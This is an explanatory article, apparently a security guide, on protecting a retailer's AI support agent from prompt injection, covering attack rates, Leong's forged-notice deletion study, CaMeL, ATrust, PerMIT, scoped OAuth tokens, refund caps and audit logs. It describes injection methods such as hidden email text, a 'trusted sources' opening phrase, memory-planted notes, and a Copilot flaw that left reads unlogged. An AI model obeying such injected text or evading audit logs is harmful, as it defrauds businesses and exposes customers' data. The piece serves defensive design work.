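The measured rate is lower than the formula predicts in every row, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If half of all scenarios are immune and attacks on the other half succeed 2% of the time, the average is still 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds in only 43% of scenarios.

This is less comforting than it looks, because the retailer doesn't know which half its help desk is in. An attacker can also learn from failures and reuse a success. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) describes an automated attacker that needed at most 62 queries to find a wording that sometimes got past a defensive prompt on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model. That wording then worked on all 120 further tasks. So a benchmark average can badly understate the danger from someone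 who already has a trick that works, though it can also overstate the danger from a stranger who tries 100 random ones.

### What can each side add to the model?

A supplier can place safeguards around the model, such as classifiers that scan incoming text for injections. On some products, these stop most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Safeguards helped much less when Opus 4.6 operated a computer screen, cutting the attackers' success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

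A retailer that moves its harness in-house will keep any such safeguards that the supplier runs as part of the model's API, but lose any built into the supplier's own browser or agent platform. If the retailer chose its supplier because of the 0.5% figure and then built its own harness around the same model, its own figure might be closer to 31.5%.

A supplier can also use what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the others. The retailer's own security staff see only what arrives at their help desk, so they may not recognise a new trick until it has worked.

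The retailer has an advantage because it knows what its agent is for. It can delete text that a human reader could not see, such as white type on a white background, and limit the length of emails. It can cap how many messages one address may send to the agent in a day, which makes it harder for an attacker to try 15 wordings in a row. It can also remove tools and tasks that the help desk does not need. A supplier that serves thousands of different businesses cannot make most of these choices for them.

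Simple filters can miss effective attacks, however. Leong used a message full of capital letters and claims of system authority to try to make GPT-5.5 delete files, but the model never did. When Leong rewrote the message as a calm request to clear temporary files, the model complied in 84% of trials. A filter that looks for phrases such as "system override" would have caught the first message but missed the second.

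Trained filters catch more attacks but also throw away more legitimate text. When Zhang and Lu added a filter called PIGuard to an agent based on GPT-4o, the average attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 47% to 1%. But the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it also fell, from 71% to 49%. A help desk can probably tolerate this better than most other users of agents, because it can send every flagged email to a member of staff.

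### Can the model judge for itself?

Leong tested how well it works to tell the model to examine each message and ignore any instruction that looks forged. The agent in the study manages files and has a tool that deletes them all. Its stored memory contains a forged notice, presented as official, with an order to delete every file, and its standing instructions don't forbid the deletion.

For the main test, in October 2026, Leong told ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to analyse the message before acting. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored each response blind for whether it treated the claim of authority as fabricated or untrustworthy. GPT-5.5 was one of the ten, so it scored its own responses, but Leong had a model from a third company reread those and no conclusion changed. The models called the deletion tool in 509 of 3,000 responses to the forged notice. In 25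 of those, both scorers found that the model had expressed doubt and then deleted the files anyway.

The 25 cases contain only 12 distinct responses, because several models gave identical answers when Leong repeated a trial. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 18 of the cases and GPT-4.1-nano the other seven. Leong had a third model read the responses, and it found that Gemini had called the notice forged, while GPT-4.1-nano had only said that it could not verify the notice.

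The first version of the study, from August 2026, reported much more dramatic numbers, with GPT-4.1-mini recognising the forgery in 98.7% of trials and deleting the files in 99.3%. Leong has withdrawn the claim. The original scoring searched for keywords, so it counted sentences such as "there is no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim" as recognition. In a repeat of the original test, the two scorers agreed on recognition in none of the 150 responses.

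In the corrected results, only 1% of the 2,508 responses in which both scorers found doubt led to a deletion. But whether a model expresses doubt depends on small changes in the instructions. When Leong told GPT-4.1-mini to analyse the message and report its findings, it expressed doubt in 141 of 150 trials and deleted the files in six. With a longer instruction that ended by telling it to proceed with the user's request, it never expressed doubt and deleted the files 150 times.

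An attacker also doesn't need to forge anything. Leong tried a casual request from a colleague who claimed no authority and only explained that the folder held old scratch files. Each of the ten models carried out the request in at least 71 of 150 trials, and six, including both Claude models, obeyed it more often than the forged notice. Complying is reasonable for a file manager with no rule against deletion. It is more worrying for a help desk, where nearly every email contains a polite request with a plausible reason.

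Leong concludes that any limit that must hold whatever the model does should be enforced outside the context window, the text the model reads. Software outside the model can check things the attacker cannot write, such as a cryptographic signature on a stored record or the list of folders a permission covers.

To test such checks, Leong ran 1,350 trials in a sandbox. The software rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before a model read them. It also blocked all 83 attempts to delete files outside the permitted folder. But when a properly signed record contained a malicious request to delete files inside the permitted folder, the deletion went through in 31 of 42 trials. The support agent would have the same weakness, because a check outside the model can refuse a refund on someone else's order but cannot determine whether the sender of a valid request deserves the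 money.

The study has weaknesses. Leong worked alone, used models to score the responses, and has not released the code or data. The sandbox trials show only that the checks did what Leong wrote them to do, since no attacker tried to get around them. But the case for outside enforcement does not depend much on the exact percentages. It would hold even if models rarely obeyed malicious emails, because the retailer cannot predict which ones they will obey.

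### Keeping the reader away from the tools

The support agent is easy to hijack because one model both reads the email and chooses the tool calls. A retailer can split the two jobs. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, trace this design to Willison, who proposed it in 2023 as the dual-model pattern. One model plans and has access to tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The kettle email could go through such an agent as follows:

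1. The harness stores the email under the label EMAIL-1 and tells the planning model only that a customer has written.
2. The planning model asks for the order number and the type of complaint in EMAIL-1.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and answers both questions. The harness stores the order number as ORDER-1. It shows the planning model only that label and the type of complaint, which must come from a fixed list such as "damaged", "late" or "other".
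4. The planning model sees "damaged" and requests a lookup and then a refund for ORDER-1. The harness puts in the real number and runs the tools.
5. The quarantined model drafts an apology, and the mail tool sends it to the customer.

If the email contains a hidden order to fetch other customers' records, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot fetch anything. The attacker no longer controls the plan, but he can still influence the values that go into it. For example, he could make the quarantined model return another customer's order number. The harness would then look up the wrong record, and details from that record might end up in the reply.

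CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), closes much of this gap. Its planning model writes the whole plan as a short program before any model reads the email. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and calls the quarantined model whenever it needs a value from the email. It also records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks this record against a set of rules before every tool call.

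For the support agent, the retailer could write a rule that an order number taken from an email is valid only if the order belongs to the verified sender. Another rule could allow a reply containing details from a customer's record to go only to that customer's address. If the attacker supplies someone else's order number, the interpreter stops the lookup or asks a member of staff. The email's wording has no effect on these checks, because the interpreter is not a language model and does not follow instructions in emails.

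### How much useful work does CaMeL lose?

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. When Zhang and Lu ran CaMeL themselves with GPT-4o, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 34% of tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 71% without CaMeL. With Kimi-K2.5, a newer model, it completed 43%, compared with 90% without CaMeL.

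Zhang and Lu were testing CaMeL as a rival to their own design, so they had little reason to tune it carefully, and the difference between 77% and 34% suggests that results depend heavily on the set-up. If CaMeL failed on a similar share of the retailer's emails, staff would have to handle about 700 more emails a month by the developers' figures, or 3,700 more by Zhang and Lu's. AgentDojo's tasks are more varied than a help desk's, so neither number is a forecast.

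On another benchmark, AgentDyn, CaMeL with GPT-4o completed no tasks. Jiang and colleagues note that AgentDyn's developers also recorded zero. The benchmark contains 60 long tasks in which the agent has to follow legitimate instructions it encounters along the way, such as entering a verification code from an email. CaMeL's planning model writes its program before these instructions are read, so the program cannot respond to them.

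Many help desk jobs are more predictable than that. Dealing with a damaged kettle, a late parcel or a change of address takes a known series of steps, so the retailer could write and test the programs itself. It may have to, because CaMeL assumes that the person making the request is trustworthy. That is true of an employee who asks an assistant to summarise her inbox, but the support agent's requests come from strangers. The trusted request therefore has to be the retailer's own standing instruction, with the customer's email treated purely as data.

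### Two more flexible designs

ATrust and PerMIT both try to recover the work that a strict separation loses. ATrust, by Zhang and Lu, starts by trusting only the user's request. Whenever a tool returns text, a small model they trained for this purpose splits it into pieces of information and labels each as related or unrelated to the task. The agent adds the related pieces to what it trusts and uses this larger set to judge the next text it receives.

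With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, ATrust reduced the attack success rate from 38% to 4%, and the agent completed 63% of tasks, up from 53% without any defence. The models processed only 9% to 16% more text. This looks like a much better trade-off than CaMeL's, but a language model is again making the security decision. Zhang and Lu tested an attack that exploits this by opening the injection with "The following information sources are all trusted and useful." On GPT-4o-mini, this opening raised the attack success rate from 4% to 12%.

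ATrust also suits the support agent less well than an office assistant. If an office assistant is booking a flight, a relevance test can catch a hidden order to email the company's accounts to a stranger, because the order is unrelated to the task. A fraudulent demand for a refund is relevant to a support agent's work, so the test can miss it.

PerMIT protects an agent's long-term memory, where an injection from one email can stay inactive until a later email triggers it. Suppose a malicious email gets the support agent to store a note saying that a certain customer always receives refunds without checks. Under PerMIT, the harness marks the note as untrusted because it came from an email. A quarantined model can search such notes, but the main agent sees only a label in place of the text. To use the note in a sensitive action, the agent needs approval at a gate, where a person or another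 model sees the exact text, its source and the original instruction.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, if this software works as specified, no untrusted text from memory reaches a sensitive tool without such an approval, and they checked the core of the proof by computer. They then tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks that hide in memory. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the type of memory. None succeeded when a language model made the decisions at PerMIT's gate.

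How much useful work was lost depended heavily on which model acted as gatekeeper. When the agent ran on Kimi-K2.5, a score for useful work fell from 90 with a perfect gatekeeper to 50 with one of the small models. Approvals also last longer than a retailer might expect. Once someone approves a value for a tool, the agent can reuse it with that tool in a different task without asking. If an employee approves an email address for one apology, the agent may later send something else there. Jiang and colleagues have also not yet tested attackers who keep rewriting their text until a real gatekeeper approves it, which is the most important remaining test given what happened to the twelve defences in 2025.

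### Lies that contain no instructions

None of these designs can detect a false claim in an email. If a customer falsely claims that her kettle arrived cracked, her email contains no instructions for the model. The quarantined model correctly reports the claimed damage, the order is hers, and the program pays the refund as planned. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in PerMIT, where "trusted" text comes from an approved source but may not be accurate.

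Human staff also fall for false complaints, and retailers dealt with them long before they had agents. The separation at least reduces a new kind of attack, in which an email takes over the agent, to an old kind that retailers already know how to limit. They can ask for a photograph, cap refunds per customer or look for people who complain about every order.

### Who can build the separation?

Suppliers' products could include such a design, but buyers can't easily tell from the outside whether they do. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft has developed FIDES, which tracks untrusted data through an agent much as CaMeL does. According to Jiang and colleagues, FIDES can hide tool results from the main model and let a quarantined model answer questions about them in a fixed format. PYMNTS also lists methods that use a single model, such as stronger system prompts and "spotlighting", which marks untrusted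 text inside the prompt. A given Microsoft product may not use FIDES. The low attack rates that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 come from better-trained models and added safeguards, not from an enforced separation. A buyer can ask the supplier whether the model that chooses the tool calls ever reads the customer's text.

Running the harness in-house can make an agent harder to hijack, because the harness controls what input each model receives. A retailer that runs its own harness can keep the email from the planning model, while one that rents a platform can do so only if the supplier offers the option.

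The retailer can still put a quarantined model in front of the platform, much like the two sessions that would bring the agent closer to Meta's Rule of Two. A small program on the retailer's server would have this model turn each email into the same short form. Ordinary code would check that the order exists and belongs to the sender, and the supplier's agent would receive only the form. The platform's model would then receive no customer prose that could carry instructions, and if the quarantined model also runs in-house, the supplier never receives the email. The agent's replies become more formulaic, because the form leaves out details such as the kettle being a wedding present. Staff also have to handle every email that does not fit the form. If that is one in ten, they will have 1,000 a month to answer.

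## How much harm can scoped APIs prevent?

Even a well-defended model may occasionally follow a malicious email, so the retailer also needs to limit what the agent can do when that happens. A scoped API is an interface that lets its caller perform only specified operations on specified data, for a limited time. With one in front of the customer database, the support agent could read only the record of the customer who wrote in. The API would reject requests for the other 199,999 records, even if an attacker had hijacked the agent.

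### Keys, logins and task tokens

The quickest way to connect the agent is to give its tools an API key, a long random string that the database accepts as proof of permission. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by engineers from six companies, calls such keys an antipattern for agents. A key doesn't show who is using it, and it usually stays valid for a long time because replacing it is awkward. With a general key to the database, the agent can read all 200,000 records even when no customer has written in.

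Lending the agent an employee's login can be worse. The login covers everything the employee can do, perhaps including her mailbox and shared files, and the logs record the agent's actions as hers. *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), from a group at the OpenID Foundation, an identity-standards body, calls this practice the most pressing threat to agent systems. Group members report seeing insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. This evidence is anecdotal, and the foundation promotes the standards it recommends as an alternative. Still, the practice is plausible, because identity teams told the group that they get days rather than months to connect an agent.

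A task token is a better starting point. As OpenAI describes it, a system creates the token when a task begins and binds it to the agent's runtime and to the person or system that started the task. The harness then exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each for one resource and one action. This exchange can be handled by a credential broker, a service that keeps the long-lived secrets and gives the agent's tools only these narrow credentials. Kasselman and colleagues add that the model must never have access to credentials, because a prompt injection could make it reveal them.

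The OpenID Foundation's group recommends that most agent tokens expire within minutes, and reports finding tokens with four-month lifetimes in production. A short lifetime mainly limits what a thief can do with a copied token. It does much less against a hijacked agent, because the harness will fetch a new token whenever the old one expires. Software can also read thousands of records in a minute if the token allows it. For the support agent, a token's narrow scope therefore matters more than its short lifetime.

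### One exchange for the kettle email

Most of the mechanism behind scoped APIs comes from OAuth, a common standard for giving programs limited access without giving them a user's password. An authorization server determines what to allow and issues an access token. The resource server, which holds the data or the money, accepts or refuses the token.

Ordinary OAuth permissions, called scopes, are short labels that work for reading a profile but cannot express a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. Two extensions make OAuth precise enough for the support agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) specifies how a program trades one token for another. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, RFC 9396) specifies how a program asks for a permission in detail.

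Suppose the retailer runs its own authorization server and uses both extensions. The kettle email could then go as follows:

1. The mail system checks the sender, and the help desk software opens a ticket linked to her customer number. The software creates a signed task token with permission to read her record and to refund one of her orders, up to £50. No model takes part in this step.
2. The model requests a lookup. The harness sends the authorization server the task token (as the "subject token"), the agent's own credential (as the "actor token") and the address of the customer database. In a field named "authorization_details", it asks to read the record with her customer number.
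3. The authorization server verifies both tokens, compares the request with the task and issues an access token for that one record. The token in Jones and colleagues' own example lasts 60 seconds.
4. The lookup tool presents the access token to the database's API. The API checks that the token is still valid, that it is for this database and that it covers the requested record, and then returns the record.
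5. When the model requests the refund, the harness makes a second exchange, this time for the payment system, the order number and £40. The token from step 3 would be useless there.

If a hidden passage makes the model request someone else's record, the authorization server rejects the request at step 3. If the harness skips the exchange and reuses a token it already has, the database rejects it at step 4.

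The standard makes the actor token optional, but the retailer should include it so that the new token can contain both identities and the database can apply stricter rules to the agent than to the staff. Without the actor token, the exchange produces what Jones and colleagues call impersonation, where the database cannot distinguish the agent from the party it acts for.

The harness should also request a separate token for each action, because a token that covers several scopes at several services allows every scope at every service. For example, a single token for "read" and "write" at both the database and the payment system could allow writes to the database, even though no step needs them.

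### What the agent standards add

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which covers only part of this exchange. The 28 July 2026 version of its *Authorization* specification makes authorization optional. A server that supports it must reject any token issued for another server, so a token for the product catalogue will not work at the payment server.

The specification lists the standards it builds on, which do not include token exchange or rich authorization requests. Its permissions are plain labels such as "files:read". An MCP server in front of the customer database could therefore comply with the specification and still grant "read customers". The retailer itself has to limit the permission to one ticket.

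Permissions can also grow during a session. When a token lacks a required permission, the server identifies it, and the client (the program that calls the server) can request a new token that adds it to the old permissions. This "step-up" suits a person at a screen who would rather not log in repeatedly, but an agent that works for hours may collect far more authority than its current task requires. The Model Context Protocol allows a client that acts on its own behalf to abort instead. The retailer should probably have the support agent do that and pass the ticket to staff.

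Kasselman and colleagues combine OAuth, token exchange and several newer mechanisms into one scheme for agents. One of these, the transaction token, contains the details of a single transaction. An attacker who finds a refund's token in a log file cannot use it for a larger refund, because the amount would not match the one in the token.

The scheme is still a draft. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' text, and draft-ietf-wimse-aims had replaced it by 9 September 2026. Adoption makes the approach more likely to last, but the details may change, so a supplier's claim to comply with the draft means little yet.

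### One record or 200,000

The choice of credential changes what a single hijacked email can reach:

| The agent's authority | Records within reach | Refunds within reach | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting API keys | 200,000 | Any order | Someone replaces the keys |
| An employee's login | All that the employee can see | All that the employee can issue | The session ends or someone cancels it |
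| Token for "read customers" | 200,000 | None | It expires, but the harness can renew it |
| Tokens for one ticket | 1 | One order, up to £50 | Each expires, and the task ends with the ticket |

If each ticket's token only gives the agent access to the record of the customer who sent it, an attacker who wanted all 200,000 records would have to write from 200,000 customers' addresses. A rate limit on a broad permission protects less, because a hijacked agent limited to 100 lookups an hour could still read 600 other customers' records in six hours.

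With the narrow permission, the agent cannot look up orders for customers who write from a different address from the one they ordered with. If 5% of customers do this, it affects 500 emails a month. The retailer could send these customers a link to log in, or have staff deal with them.

### Who should enforce the limit?

A check in the harness is easy to add, but whoever runs the harness controls the check. If a supplier runs it, the retailer may not be able to confirm that the check still works after an update. A gateway can run on the retailer's side. It allows each tool call, refuses it or holds it for approval, and it can compare the call with earlier ones. But it can't stop calls that bypass it, such as those made with a payment key left in the sandbox.

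Every route to a refund ends at the payment system, so a check there is the hardest to avoid. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, such as setting payment thresholds in the payment system. Suppose a supplier runs the harness with a token that permits a £40 refund on one order. If the harness requests £4,000, the payment system refuses, whether the cause was a malicious email, a faulty update or an intruder at the supplier.

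This protection depends on the retailer deciding who gets which tokens, so it fails if the supplier's platform holds a general payment key. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), whose author works at Anthropic, proposes a way to avoid this for platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform signs a statement that identifies the agent, and the agent presents it to the authorization server that protects the resource. If the retailer runs that server, it still decides which tokens the agent gets, even though a supplier runs the agent. The proposal is a first draft from August 2026, so the retailer can't count on suppliers supporting it.

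The payment system also has to check the details in the token. Lodderstedt and colleagues expect the authorization server and the resource server, here the payment system, to enforce a permission together. If the payment system checks only that the token is genuine, a token issued for a £40 refund can be used for a £400 one.

An older database or an outside payment company may not be able to read such details. The retailer can then put its own small service in front of that system to check the token, and make it the only program that holds the long-lived key. Attackers will want to break into that service, but its code can be short enough to test thoroughly, as Anderson's panel required of a reference monitor.

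### Refusing everything that no rule allows

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, published guidance on agents in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, the most important pattern in it is default-deny at the tool call. A policy engine, which is ordinary software, examines each call and refuses it unless a rule allows it. The support agent might need only three rules:

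- allow a lookup if the record belongs to the ticket's customer;
- allow a refund if the order is hers, nobody has refunded it before and the amount is at most £50;
- allow one reply, to the address that opened the ticket.

Any call that isn't explicitly allowed fails, including calls to tools that a supplier adds in an update. The guidance names two policy engines, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. AWS developed Cedar, so it has an interest here, but the principle is much older. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975 that systems refuse access by default.

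Under the guidance, an agent should also be unable to retrieve any record that the person it acts for could not retrieve through the normal application. Help Net Security reports that the retrieval system should enforce this limit by filtering results before they reach the model. For a help desk, a sensible standard is what the customer could see in her own online account, which would exclude the internal notes and fraud scores that staff see.

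*Progent* (2025) is a research system for this kind of control. A developer wraps the agent's tools in Progent's software, which checks each call against rules that allow or forbid it under stated conditions. A language model can write the rules for each request and revise them as the agent works. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes this design because people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and because an injection in a tool result may cause the model to loosen the rules when it revises them. The retailer can avoid the second problem by setting its three rules in advance and not letting any model edit them.

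Leong's sandbox trials showed that fixed limits can block whatever falls outside them, but not a malicious request that falls inside. Rules can also block useful work, as CaMeL's lost tasks suggest. CaMeL's rules may not explain the whole loss, though, because it also keeps the planning model away from untrusted text. The retailer would have to test its three rules on its own emails to see how much useful work they block.

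### Putting a figure on the loss

A cap on each refund does not limit how many refunds the agent issues. To find the most it could lose before someone intervenes, the retailer can multiply three numbers:

maximum loss = cap per refund × refunds allowed per hour × hours until detection

With a cap of £50 per refund, a limit of 20 refunds an hour and six hours until detection, the maximum loss is £6,000. If the retailer detects the problem in 30 minutes, the maximum falls to £500. The speed of detection depends largely on the retailer's logs.

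The loss stays at £500 only if the payment system enforces a gap of at least three minutes between refunds. If it only limits the number per hour, a hijacked agent can issue all 20 in the first minute, and the retailer loses £1,000. The limit must also cover all of the agent's sessions together, because if each session had its own limit, an attacker using ten sessions at once could take ten times as much.

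Losses continue after detection until refunds stop. Under Jones and colleagues' standard, cancelling a task token does not automatically cancel the access tokens that came from it. If the agent holds an access token that allows any refund within the cap and stays valid for an hour after the alarm, the losses last 90 minutes instead of 30 and rise from £500 to £1,500. With a 60-second token, the delay adds only about £17.

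A lower hourly limit may block very few legitimate refunds. The retailer receives 10,000 emails a month, or about 14 an hour. If one in five asks for a refund, the agent issues about three refunds in an average hour. A limit of 10 would leave room for a busy morning and halve the maximum loss.

Limiting each token to a single order makes the maximum harder to reach. A malicious email can then produce only one refund, on one of the sender's own orders, so an attacker would need 20 real purchases to reach the hourly limit. The limit is still worth having, because the help desk software might create the wrong tokens, or many people might discover the same trick.

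The formula works for refunds because amounts of money can be added together, but it works poorly for personal data. Revealing one customer's address may be harmless, while revealing another's may put her in danger, and a disclosure can't be undone.

### Permissions that are wider than the task

Someone has to turn "deal with this complaint" into a list of permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen before the agent requests access, but their draft doesn't cover how to do it. A retailer whose customers mostly write about damaged goods, late parcels and changes of address can write a permission template for each and send other messages to staff.

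Choosing permissions in advance is much harder for an office assistant. "Sort out my trip to Lisbon" might require the calendar, the mailbox and a company card, and nobody can say beforehand which messages matter. A model could propose the permissions, but it should do so before it reads any untrusted text, because otherwise an attacker could influence them. In practice, a general assistant will often either have broad permissions or constantly interrupt the user.

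Detailed permissions also take work to set up between companies. Lodderstedt and colleagues let each API define its own fields, so there is no standard way to tell whether one request covers more than another. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that a program cannot look up which fields an API expects, so the two sides have to agree on them privately. This is easy when the retailer runs both the harness and the database, but when a supplier runs the harness, the two companies must also negotiate the fields.

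### Allowed steps that add up to harm

Two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. OpenAI gives the example of reading sensitive data and sending messages outside the company, and recommends testing permissions in combination as well as individually. The support agent's three rules guard against this combination because the agent can read only the record of the person it replies to. However, an attacker who has taken over a customer's mailbox would still receive that customer's details in a normal reply.

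Other combinations are harder to foresee. Suppose the retailer later lets the agent change a delivery address and order a replacement. A customer forwards a message that appears to come from her courier but contains hidden instructions from an attacker. The agent changes her address to the attacker's and then sends a replacement kettle there. The API allows both calls because they concern her own account.

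A gateway that logs earlier calls could hold any replacement that follows a recent change of address. This works for the combinations of calls the retailer has thought of, but staff will probably discover some others only after an attacker has used them.

The text of the agent's reply is another gap. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* criticizes Progent for checking tool calls but not the text an agent produces. Even if a rule fixes who receives the support agent's reply, the hidden passage in the courier's message could make the agent tell the customer to call a fraudster's number. The retailer can reduce this risk by sending replies from templates, where the model fills in only a name, an order number and an amount, though apologies to customers would then sound stiffer.

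### Allowed actions for a wrong purpose

Tighter permissions cannot stop a customer who lies about a cracked kettle, since an honest customer needs exactly the same ones.

The retailer can limit how much it loses to each lie. With one refund per order and a £50 cap, a liar gains at most £50 and must have bought something first. But an agent may make this old kind of fraud spread faster. If one wording reliably gets the model to approve a refund, a hundred customers can copy it from a web forum, whereas staff would probably notice a hundred identical stories. A limit per customer doesn't stop this, so the retailer also needs the hourly limit on all refunds.

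### Staff who approve everything

Asking a person to approve each action works badly as a safeguard at scale. The OpenID Foundation's group warns of consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" by reflex because an agent asks hundreds or thousands of times in a session. The group offers no measurements, so its account doesn't show how many bad requests a tired reviewer would approve. The group recommends that people set the rules in advance and that the agent ask only in defined cases.

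If one in five of the retailer's emails asks for a refund, staff would have 2,000 requests a month to approve, which at a minute each is about 33 hours of nearly identical decisions. If only refunds above £50 need approval, and 5% of refunds are that large, staff see 100 a month, or about five each working day, and have time to open the order and look at the photograph. This is compatible with the AWS and SANS guidance, which sends high-impact actions to a person regardless of the model's confidence and lets low-impact ones run unattended when confidence is high.

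OpenAI recommends that approval requests show reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, so a useful request would read "refund £300 on this order to this card", not "allow payment tool". Kasselman and colleagues add that the authorization server should ask for confirmation itself, for instance through a notification on the reviewer's phone, before it issues the token, because a click in the agent's own interface is not enough. If the server accepted that click, the retailer would be relying on the harness, which may belong to a supplier, to report it correctly.

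Even an attentive reviewer mostly sees what the customer sent, so a customer who convincingly lies that a £300 coffee machine is broken, using a photograph of someone else's, may fool both the agent and the reviewer.

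## What can audit logs show, and who should keep them?

Some wrongful refunds will get past both the payment limits and the reviewers. The retailer then has to work out what happened, whether it could happen again and whether other customers were involved. That requires audit logs, which are lasting records of who did what and when. The support agent's work leaves entries in several logs, some of which a supplier may hold.

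### Five places that record an agent's work

OpenAI recommends combining records from the gateway, the harness and the machine the agent runs on. The model supplier and the systems the agent acts on can keep records too.

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The prompts it received and the model's answers | Whether a requested refund took place |
| Harness | The email, the full prompt, and each tool call and result in order | Actions that bypass the harness |
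| Gateway | Each call, the rule that allowed or refused it, and any approval | Why the model made the call, or calls that took another route |
| Affected resource, such as the payment system | What changed, when, and with which credential | Which email led to the change |
| Host machine | Programs that ran, files they opened and network connections | What the agent was trying to achieve |

The payment system's log is the best evidence that money moved. But it records only which credential was used, so if the agent and staff share an account, an investigator can't tell which of them issued a refund. Sharing seems to be common. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 43% of organisations surveyed use shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity. It also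 reports that 68% cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) says they cannot do so "very clearly", so some of the 68% may be able to distinguish them fairly well. The survey had 228 responses, and Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions.

The host machine's log can show activity that the harness never recorded, but usually only the company that runs the machine can collect it. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, can run on an employee's computer or in Anthropic's cloud. *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that customers can put their own security sensor inside the virtual machine on the employee's computer, but not in cloud sessions.

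### Reconstructing one wrongful refund

Suppose a customer writes that her £45 toaster never arrived. Small print under her signature states that the courier has confirmed the loss and no further checks are necessary. The retailer's standing instructions require the agent to look up the delivery status before it refunds a missing parcel, but the agent skips this step and pays. Three weeks later, the courier produces a signed delivery receipt.

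OpenAI's guide lists the minimum that an organisation should record. For this refund, the entries might be:

| Minimum field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the task, which agent did it, and the task itself | Help desk software opened ticket 5127 for this customer and gave it to the support agent | Harness |
| Relevant context and policy, with as little sensitive content as possible | The email's ID, and the versions of the standing instructions and refund rules | Harness and gateway |
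| Tool action and destination | Refund of £45 on her order, sent to the payment system | Gateway |
| Approvals and enforcement decisions | Allowed: her order, no earlier refund, under £50, no human approval required | Gateway |
| Result and material effect | £45 paid to her card at 10:42 | Payment system |
| Link to other security records | Ticket number on every entry | All |

The ticket number links the records used in the reconstruction. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a similar method for Cowork, in which every event that follows from a single prompt carries the same identifier.

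An investigator can start from the payment and work backwards. The gateway's entry shows that the refund rule worked as written. The harness log contains no delivery lookup, so the agent skipped a step its instructions required. The stored prompt includes the small print.

This still doesn't prove that the small print caused the refund, because models also skip steps by mistake. To test it, the investigator can disconnect the tools and rerun the stored prompt 50 times with the small print and 50 times without it. If the model skips the lookup in 30 of the runs with the small print and one of the runs without it, the customer almost certainly hijacked the agent. Either way, the retailer can add a gateway rule that refuses refunds for missing parcels until a delivery lookup confirms the loss.

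### The same refund without the harness log

Suppose a supplier runs the harness and keeps its log, while the retailer still runs the tools and the gateway. The retailer can still show which ticket led to the refund, which call the agent made, which rule allowed it and what changed. It can also show from the gateway's log that no delivery lookup took place. The investigator can find the small print in the original email, which is on the retailer's mail server.

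But she can't confirm that the model ever read it. A filter at the supplier may have removed it, and the real cause may have been a note that an earlier email had planted in the agent's memory. She doesn't know which model answered or whether the supplier had just updated the harness. If the agent also ran a web search on the supplier's platform, the search terms may have contained the customer's details, and the retailer's logs wouldn't show the search.

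Without the exact prompt, she can't repeat the test either. The retailer knows how much it lost and can tighten its refund rule, but it can't tell whether the cause was a hijack, a mistake or a faulty update. If the supplier also runs the tools, the retailer may have only the email and the payment. The contract determines whether the supplier must hand over its log, and the log may be incomplete.

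### Gaps in suppliers' logs

In July 2025, Zack Korman found such a gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's files and emails. Normally, when a user asks Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log shows that Copilot opened it. Korman's account, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* (Pistachio), reports that the log stayed empty if the user asked Copilot not to link to the file. heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry rather than an empty log. Either way, an investigator could not have learned from the log which file Copilot had read.

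Korman found the flaw by chance when he noticed missing entries while testing a product that relied on the log, so ordinary users could have triggered it by accident too. He later learned that Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had reported the problem a year earlier. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman it would release a full fix on 17 August. It assigned no CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability, and told him it had no plans to inform customers. Customers who heard nothing had no reason to distrust their logs. Pistachio sells security products, and Korman's claim that most Copilot customers' logs are probably wrong is a guess, but Microsoft did accept and fix the flaw.

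The log entry apparently depended on how Copilot presented its answer, when it should have depended on whether Copilot opened the file. Even when the log works, it records Copilot's reads as Copilot interactions, so an investigator who searches only for ordinary file accesses will miss them.

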